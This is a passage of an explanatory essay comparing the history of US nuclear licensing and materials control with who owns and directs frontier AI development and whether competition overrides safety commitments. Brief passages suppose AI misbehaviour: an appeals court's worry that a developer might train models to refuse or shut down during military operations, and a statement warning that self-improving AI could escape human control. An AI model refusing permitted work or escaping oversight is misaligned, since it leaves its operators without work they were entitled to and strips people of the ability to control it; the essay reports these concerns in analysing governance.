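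Anderson used the industry's need for this law to pass reforms that the AEC opposed. The Act gave the expert panel permanent legal status, made its reports on reactor applications public, and required public hearings on those applications. The AEC accepted these terms because it did not want to risk losing the insurance. The companies' reluctance won them a large public subsidy and gave Congress a chance to tighten oversight.

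### Private ownership

In August 1964 Congress ended compulsory government ownership of special nuclear materials with *Public Law 88-489* (1964), the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act. The act left the AEC's regulatory powers intact and required a licence to own or possess the materials. The AEC had to stop leasing fuel to power companies by mid-1973, after which they would have to buy it. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and promised that the necessary controls would stay.

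| Act | Who could own the material | Who could hold it | Who could own a power reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | The AEC | The AEC, its contractors and approved users | In practice, only the government |
| 1954 | The government | Government bodies, contractors and licensed companies | Licensed companies as well as public bodies |
| 1964 | Licensed companies as well as the government | Government bodies, contractors and licensed companies | Licensed companies as well as public bodies |

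Licensing was easier to impose because the American state owned the material before it licensed companies. In 1954 the government held the fuel, the enrichment plants and most of the secrets. Companies had no nuclear business to defend, and a licence gave them something new. AI developers already had models, chips and paying customers when legislators began to discuss licences, so a licensing law would restrict work they were free to do.

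Governments can also impose licensing on industries that began in private hands. Airlines and drug makers were private businesses before Congress required federal approval of their products. The nuclear case shows that licensing can continue after privatization, but not how hard licensing would have been if companies had owned the uranium from the start.

### The missing uranium at Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made reactor fuel in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Zalman Shapiro, a chemist who had worked on the first nuclear submarine, founded it in 1957. Most of NUMEC's highly enriched uranium came through government contracts and belonged to the government.

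The AEC decided in 1955 not to impose detailed accounting or security rules on licensees. Uranium was valuable, companies had to pay for losses, and theft carried heavy criminal penalties, so the AEC expected "prudent businessmen" to look after it. The General Accounting Office (1967), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced the problems at Apollo directly to this policy. Contractors running the government's own plants had to follow a much fuller accounting system. Moving the work to private plants weakened control at first because the AEC relied on the companies' financial interest.

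AEC staff knew about the problems for years. A 1960 survey found inadequate control of the material. In 1962 inspectors found that NUMEC had not taken a physical inventory for over a year and could not tell which part of the plant was losing uranium. The AEC's New York office complained that the inspectors should have judged the company by "generally accepted business standards", but the auditors noted that no such standards existed for nuclear material. In 1964 inspectors found mislabelled containers and more uranium under some contracts than the books showed. The AEC cancelled another survey that year after delays, including one to let a new NUMEC accountant settle in.

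In 1965, when NUMEC was closing out a contract for rocket-reactor fuel, investigators calculated that the plant had lost 178 kilograms of uranium-235 since it opened. They could attribute 84.2 kilograms to known causes, such as waste and discharges, which left 93.8 kilograms unexplained. That is almost four of the IAEA's significant quantities. By the end of 1966 NUMEC's records showed total losses of about 260 kilograms, or 1.2% of everything it had received.

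NUMEC paid for the missing material and blamed the loss on its manufacturing processes. Much of its work was new, and it described one job as extremely dirty and dusty. Uranium collected in filters, scrap and buried waste, where workers could not measure it well. The company dug up two burial pits and recovered some of the uranium. The AEC found no evidence of theft but could not rule it out.

Others suspected that someone had sent the uranium to Israel for its weapons programme. In *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents, Mattson considers the evidence for this strong but not conclusive. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI about seeing armed strangers load what looked like uranium containers onto a truck in early 1965, with shipping papers for Israel. Four Israelis with links to intelligence visited the plant in 1968. Glenn Seaborg, a former AEC chairman, wrote in his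 diary in 1978 that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had found American enriched uranium near Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex. Mattson argues that the uranium's reported enrichment, 97.7%, matched the US Navy reactor fuel that NUMEC processed.

The physical evidence would be the most persuasive, but the CIA has not released the measurements. Other American companies handled navy fuel, so even a perfect match would not identify Apollo as the source. The employee spoke fifteen years after the event. Shapiro was never charged and died in 2016.

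Auditors in 1978 could not determine whether a diversion had occurred and complained that the CIA and FBI had withheld documents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010). Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner who studied the case with Mattson, concluded that the uranium ended up in Israel. When the plant closed, about 337 kilograms of uranium remained unaccounted for, most of it from the years when NUMEC ran the plant.

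The AEC's statement that it had no evidence of theft is weak evidence that none occurred, because its system was poor at detecting theft. In February 1966 its staff told the commissioners that the accounts relied on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might miss a deliberate, systematic diversion. When the FBI interviewed Shapiro that June about ties to Israel, its agents did not ask about the missing uranium.

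The AEC abandoned its 1955 policy in May 1966. In January 1967 it approved rules requiring certain licensees to submit written accounting procedures and take a physical inventory at least once a year. Much stricter rules on guards and accounting followed in the 1970s. Congress had allowed private ownership before the AEC tightened its rules, but the worst known loss, at Apollo, involved mostly government-owned uranium. The checks there failed, and government ownership did not make up for that.

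### Separating promotion from regulation

The AEC had a reason to be lenient, since it was trying to create the industry it regulated. Robert Alvarez, a former Energy Department official, told the Valley News Dispatch that the AEC was "doing everything to attract private business". Walker and Wellock acknowledge that AEC staff took safety seriously and based their early rules on the best science available. But they conclude that making weapons, promoting nuclear power and regulating it proved incompatible within one agency.

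After the Lagoona Beach dispute, congressional staff considered a separate regulator but advised against it, mainly because they thought it would struggle to recruit experts. By the early 1970s critics were accusing the AEC of weak rules on radiation, reactor safety and the environment. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian regulation in January 1975, while research, promotion and weapons work went to another agency that soon became part of the Energy Department. Public bodies handled both regulation and promotion before and after the split. The AEC had no shareholders, and its conflict of interest came from having to do both jobs.

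### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

The government is again trying to speed up nuclear construction. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to make the NRC more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Another order that month created a programme that lets the Energy Department authorize certain test reactors without an NRC licence. The department also promotes nuclear power, so for these reactors it combines the two roles that Congress separated in 1974.

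Supporters of reform want further changes. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) recommends eliminating mandatory hearings, which date from Anderson's 1957 bargain, while giving the NRC enough staff to do its job. Critics say the agency has lost its independence. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* accuses the NRC of cutting security oversight on the administration's instructions.

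One proposed change, however, would strengthen protection for some newer reactor fuels, which are more highly enriched than ordinary fuel. The same organization welcomes this proposal in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*.

Another order from May 2025 directed the Energy Department to offer companies surplus plutonium from the weapons programme for use as fuel. In October the department invited applications for roughly 20 tonnes, or about 2,500 significant quantities. It had previously planned to dilute and bury much of this material. Companies would still need federal authorization to hold any, but large commercial stocks would be harder to account for accurately. Under current NRC rules, a discrepancy of up to 6 kilograms, three-quarters of a significant quantity, could go uninvestigated at a fuel plant with an active inventory of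 two tonnes.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, blames AI companies for much of the pressure on regulators. Its report *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) says the industry hopes for 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra nuclear power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that this mismatch encourages governments to relax safety standards, including the principle that operators should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. They also object to AI companies investing in their own nuclear suppliers and to the use of language models to draft licensing documents, where a small error could have serious consequences.

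Trump's order on the NRC explicitly names AI among the industries that nuclear power should supply, but AI is not the only cause of the push for reform. The Energy Innovation Reform Project traces attempts to reform the NRC back to 1979, and Libby warned against excessive regulation in 1955. Guerra and Khlaaf's argument better supports the view that AI has added urgency to an old campaign than the view that AI started it.

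## Who owns and directs frontier AI development?

Frontier AI developed inside companies, and governments became their customers, whereas nuclear technology began as American state property and companies entered the business later, under licence. Industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. "Notable" covers influential models in general, and at the frontier every leading developer is a company or part of one. Stanford HAI also found that the developers of the most capable systems are the least open about them, and increasingly withhold training code and dataset sizes.

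### Money and computing power

At the start of 2026, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion, or about $500 billion in total. Some of that pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but most of it goes on data centres and the chips inside them. American civilian agencies spent roughly $3 billion a year on AI research in the mid-2020s. The figures are not fully comparable, because the companies are mostly buying equipment that also serves paying customers, while the agencies mostly fund researchers. Even so, no public laboratory could train a frontier model on the agencies' budget.

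The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or a little over $35 billion in today's money. Amazon alone planned to spend more than five times that in one year. The gap is smaller relative to the size of the economy. The project took about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year, while the three companies' planned spending equals about 1.6%.

Most AI computing power is also in private hands. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies held about 80% of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers, up from 40% in 2019. The database covered only a fraction of the world's machines, so the trend is more reliable than the exact share. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, roughly estimated that the United States had more than five million dedicated AI processors. El Capitan, the supercomputer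 that the US government uses to simulate nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 comparable chips, less than 1% as many.

Developers rent much of this capacity, often from companies that also invest in them. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). The company can meet these commitments only if its sales keep growing very fast or investors keep supplying money.

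### Who can overrule a chief executive?

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who can dismiss its chief executive. However, outside shareholders at most of the leading American developers cannot outvote the people in charge.

| Developer | Owner and listing | Who has the decisive say |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, with just over half of the votes |
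| Meta | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in 2026 | Elon Musk |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, unlisted | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, filed to list in October 2026 | Seven founders, with 50.1% of the votes |

In November 2023, the non-profit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but it could not keep the company together without the support of its staff and investors.

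In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with most of the rest going to employees and other investors. The Foundation alone can appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, attached conditions before allowing the change. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. Almost the same people sat on both boards at first, so the Foundation's oversight depends largely on whether they will act against a company they also direct.

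A public benefit corporation is a profit-making company whose charter names a public purpose. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated purpose, but does not rank them. A court will accept almost any balance if the directors were informed, had no personal stake, and reached a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

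Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the $380 billion valuation Anthropic received in February 2026, 2% was worth $7.6 billion, so a listing would make its directors much easier to sue. But a shareholder could sue them for giving the public too much weight or too little. Members of the public cannot sue under this law, even if a model harms them.

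Anthropic (2026) announced its filing on 26 October and said it intended to trade on Nasdaq as "ANT". It had not yet set a price or the number of shares. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, according to Wiredesk's *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders* (2026), a digest of press reports.

In 2023 Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, to keep some power away from people who profit from its sales. Wiredesk reported that the Trust would keep its right to appoint a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, and that the Trust will take charge only after enough founders have left. On this reading, the Trust protects the mission from outside investors much more than from the founders. Dario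 Amodei, a founder, owns only about 2% of the company, so its voting rules give the founders far more power than their stakes would.

### Governments as customers, investors and landlords

These companies are private but have substantial ties to governments. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in July it signed similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI.

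Foreign governments own shares in several developers. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

Governments also supply land and help with power. In July 2025 the Energy Department selected four federal sites where companies could build AI data centres and power plants. Three of them (Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River) once enriched uranium or made plutonium for the weapons programme.

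The companies are still private, like the firms that sell jet engines and satellites to governments. The practical question is whether a government can force a developer to act against its will.

### Chinese developers

China's leading developers are also companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls both. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and two younger developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. These companies compete with one another for customers and staff, much as American companies do.

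The Chinese state can direct Chinese AI companies without owning a majority of their shares. A 2017 law requires organizations to assist the intelligence services. Companies must accommodate Communist Party branches, and state bodies hold stakes of about 1% in some subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, which can come with a board seat. In 2025, regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering certain Nvidia chips.

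Public money is also more important in China. Quartz, summarizing Stanford HAI's report, put private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. It added that the comparison understates Chinese spending, because state-backed "guidance funds" have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. Even if the funds had spent all of that in one year, China would still have been behind. Despite the difference in investment, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points in March 2026.

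### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government tested its power over an AI developer in 2026. Judge Rita Lin set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

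Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic on 24 February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. If the company did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, Hegseth would name it a supply-chain risk, treating it as too dangerous to use. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential for national defence.

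Anthropic refused. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Agencies began to comply within hours. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

The formal designation followed in early March. Congress created the power to make such designations in 2010, out of concern that adversaries might sabotage military computer systems. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic answered that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The two restrictions were contract terms, and no technical mechanism enforced them.

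Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. She noted that the day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official had written "I think we are very close here" about a new contract, and that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. She also recognized that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

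On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing national-security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also worried that "overly constrained" models might shut down during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

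Katsas's concern applies even if a developer has no remote access to its models. The developer could train a future model to refuse certain military tasks, and the customer might not discover this until it needed the model to perform them. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it. However, any supplier's model carries the same risk, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than its rivals. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in having openly stated its limits.

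Lin's ruling, which remained in effect after the Washington decision, blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but the Pentagon may still keep Claude out of its own work. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had already planned to move all its classified AI work to other models by that month.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. The company argued that the ruling would let the Pentagon punish American firms for refusing its demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former officials agreed in a legal brief that the ruling threatened all defence contractors,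 as Vincent (2026) reported in a later article. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

Spread over two years, Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract is well under 1% of its current revenue. But the company told the California court that a restored ban would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, mostly because other contractors would have to drop it. The government can therefore put heavy pressure on a developer without owning a share in it. Anthropic kept both restrictions despite this pressure, but lost the Pentagon's business.

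### Executives or elected officials

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, supported the Pentagon in the Washington case. AFPI argued that a company may refuse military business, but may not embed itself in military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". It held that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war.

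Torenberg (2026) made a similar case in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, written for the venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI. He imagined that in 1945 a private company called McBombalds had built the atomic bomb. Its chief, Oppenheimer, offers President Truman two bombs with a switch that disarms them near cities, while the company keeps its own arsenal without that limit. Torenberg admitted that the right response is not obvious. But he argued that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, it is confused to treat the spread of a superweapon as "an ordinary issue of private property". He added that those who object to government control should explain why somebody else deserves the power.

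The comparison fits Anthropic's situation only in part. Claude has no equivalent of the disarming switch, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. A bomb also has one use, while most of Anthropic's customers want help with office work and software. Torenberg's complaint about ownership is harder to dismiss, but it applies equally to the companies a16z invests in. Congress acted against private ownership of nuclear materials in 1946, when it made all plutonium and enriched uranium government property. The Pentagon asked for much less from Anthropic. It wanted to use the model without restrictions, but left the company free to own it and sell it to others.

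In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, political scientist Gibbons (2026) worries that AI executives hold concentrated power over the public, similar to that of an American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Gibbons notes that people such as Altman and Amodei decide whether to release models that could harm millions, though the harm would come later and less directly, through people who misuse the models. Some members of Congress want to require more than one person's agreement before a first nuclear strike, and some other nuclear-armed countries already involve several people in the decision.

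In law, a chief executive has less freedom than a president with launch authority. Directors can delay a release or dismiss the person who ordered it. A company can also withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, though not one whose weights it has published. In practice, directors have seldom used their powers against a founder, and when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he returned within days. A president also answers to voters, whereas other shareholders cannot remove a founder who holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

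## Do commercial incentives override safety at frontier AI companies?

An accident with a company's product can cost other people far more than the company is worth, which is the most the company can lose. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It gives a profit-seeking company a reason to take risks that the public would refuse, even if its managers assess those risks correctly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm worth $200 billion has a new model ready. Further testing would delay the release, cost $4 billion in lost profit and remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The accident could cost the firm at most its own value:

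expected saving to the firm = 1% × $200 billion = $2 billion

expected saving to society = 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The firm would pay $4 billion to save $2 billion, so it does not delay. Society would gain $10 billion from the delay, or $6 billion after subtracting the firm's cost. With these figures, delay pays for the firm only if the chance of an accident is above 2%, but it pays for society if the chance is above 0.4%.

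The gap can narrow as a firm grows. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A firm that size could in principle pay for the trillion-dollar accident, so a $4 billion delay would make commercial sense. But a bigger firm also loses more sales in each week of delay, courts might not hold it responsible for all the damage, and no company could pay for the loss of a civilization. Congress weakened the same incentive for nuclear power in 1957 when it capped reactor owners' liability, but those owners still needed a licence.

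### What a race adds

A firm with rivals has another reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else, but the teams still cut safety.

Each of *n* teams in the model has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, is 0 if the team does not care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

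Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, and one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more than letting an equally careful rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = µ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

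Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. It rises when skill matters more to the outcome of the race (a higher µ), because teams then gain less by cutting corners.

Information makes matters worse. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a case with µ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
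|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 paper, models AI teams that can gain an advantage by cutting safety. In the model, a team that knows it is weak can catch up only by taking risks. If capabilities are public, the leader knows how close the second team is and cuts safety just enough to stay ahead. The paper suggested that real developers were close to the case where teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores with each release, which puts them much closer to the case where capabilities are public. The finding concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, so it is not an argument against making safety practices public.

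Although more teams generally raise the risk, adding teams can lower it if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team becomes less likely to win.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner, equally hostile teams, no customers who pay for safety and no government. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. Real companies release AI models several times a year and can learn from each other's accidents.

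The model does not include profit either. The teams could be charities or government laboratories, and their enmity could come from fear of losing customers, fear of a foreign army, or a belief that the other teams are careless.

Later theorists disagree about whether racing is rational. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be, because holding back does little to protect anyone if a rival will deploy anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in the racer's own interest because it prompts opponents to race too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These results depend on the payoffs each model assumes, so the companies' conduct is better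 evidence.

### Promises that depended on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

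On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise (Anthropic, 2026). Firstpost reported that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone.

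Anthropic also argued in the policy that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It later argued more mildly that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating wider deliberation, a statement Stephen Downes quoted in a commentary on Amodei's September essay.

The race model supports the milder claim, that the leader's withdrawal would not make the world safer. With at least three teams and public capabilities, the gap between the second and third teams is on average as large as the gap between the first and second. If the leader drops out, the new leader is therefore under the same pressure and takes the same risks. The stronger claim, that the world becomes less safe, requires the team that leaves to be more careful than those that remain. Anthropic believes this about itself,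 but all teams in the model are identical.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for published risk reports and external review, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Time magazine reported that the company still promised to delay development if its own leaders judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described the main change as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if another developer had done so first.

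Other companies' promises had similar exceptions. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the decision, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under clauses like these, one careless release could lead several companies to lower their standards, as each responded to the others.

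Anthropic's withdrawal of its safety promise is the best evidence that competition overrides such commitments, because the company named competition as a reason. The promise was easy to keep in 2023, when dangerous capabilities were distant, and Anthropic withdrew it as those capabilities came closer. The withdrawal alone does not show that Anthropic has trained a model the old policy would have stopped.

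### Hurried tests and departing staff

In May 2024 OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week, according to employees who spoke to the Washington Post. It sent invitations to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The following year the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

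Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tried out a version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without waiting for approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. The case is minor because no harm followed, but it is better evidence than most because the company admitted it.

Kokotajlo was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, which later dropped the demand. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team working on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People who leave a company are more likely to be unhappy with it than those who stay, and Leike went to a competitor, Anthropic. But an Anthropic employee also quit over safety concerns in September 2026, according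 to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

Two months later CAIS organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which alleges that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". CAIS released it the day before the company's shares began trading, and more than 1,000 people have signed. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories include safety researchers as well as "accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible.

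CAIS based the accusation on three charges: that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The statement itself refers to lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a phrase that both supporters and opponents of more regulation can endorse. Its introduction concedes that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. Only the charge of hypocrisy is specific to Anthropic, and a hypocritical developer is not necessarily the most dangerous one.

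### Costs that companies have accepted

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws, and withheld it from public release. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites the episode as proof that the risks of misuse "are no longer hypothetical". Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model, but it could still use Mythos itself, and the announcement advertised its models' capabilities. In 2022 Anthropic held back an early version of its chatbot Claude for several months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and became the market leader. Anthropic also lost the Pentagon's business in 2026 when it refused to lift two restrictions on military use.

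Companies have also begun to let in outside evaluators. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. Under his plan the evaluators verify safety practices, report incidents and help to assess models, but the plan does not give them the power to block a release. In October the company announced that it had given such access to six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in November.

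Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed in November that the law should limit how fast AI may improve itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. The company therefore accepts on its own about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. A company might behave this way if it took the danger seriously but competition limited what it would do about it.

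Some employees also want a slower pace. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many signatories probably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. But they only asked governments to act, whereas OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023 to get Sam Altman back.

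### Where customers pay for safety

A company's interest in safety also depends on who buys its products. CNAS distinguishes four markets.

| Market | Demand for safety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Fairly strong, because of regulation, liability and reputation | Buyers cannot easily tell which models are safe |
| Consumers | Weaker | Users bear little of the harm done to others |
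| Governments | Strongest for reliability and catastrophic risks | They may press developers to remove safeguards |
| The developer itself | Uncertain | Outsiders see little of what happens |

People in the industry expect business customers to become the most lucrative market, and Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from them. CNAS finds this encouraging because developers may then compete to show that their models are reliable. But a Census Bureau survey found that only 18% of American businesses used AI for any function. Buyers also struggle to compare models. Developers publish "model cards" describing their tests, but the cards follow no common standard and seem to be written mainly for other developers.

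Commercial and public interests align best when a product's failure harms the customer. A bank will pay for a model that does not delete its records, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger design a virus, since everyone would share the benefit. The trillion-dollar loss in the invented example would fall mostly on people who never bought the product, so customers would not give the company the missing incentive to prevent it.

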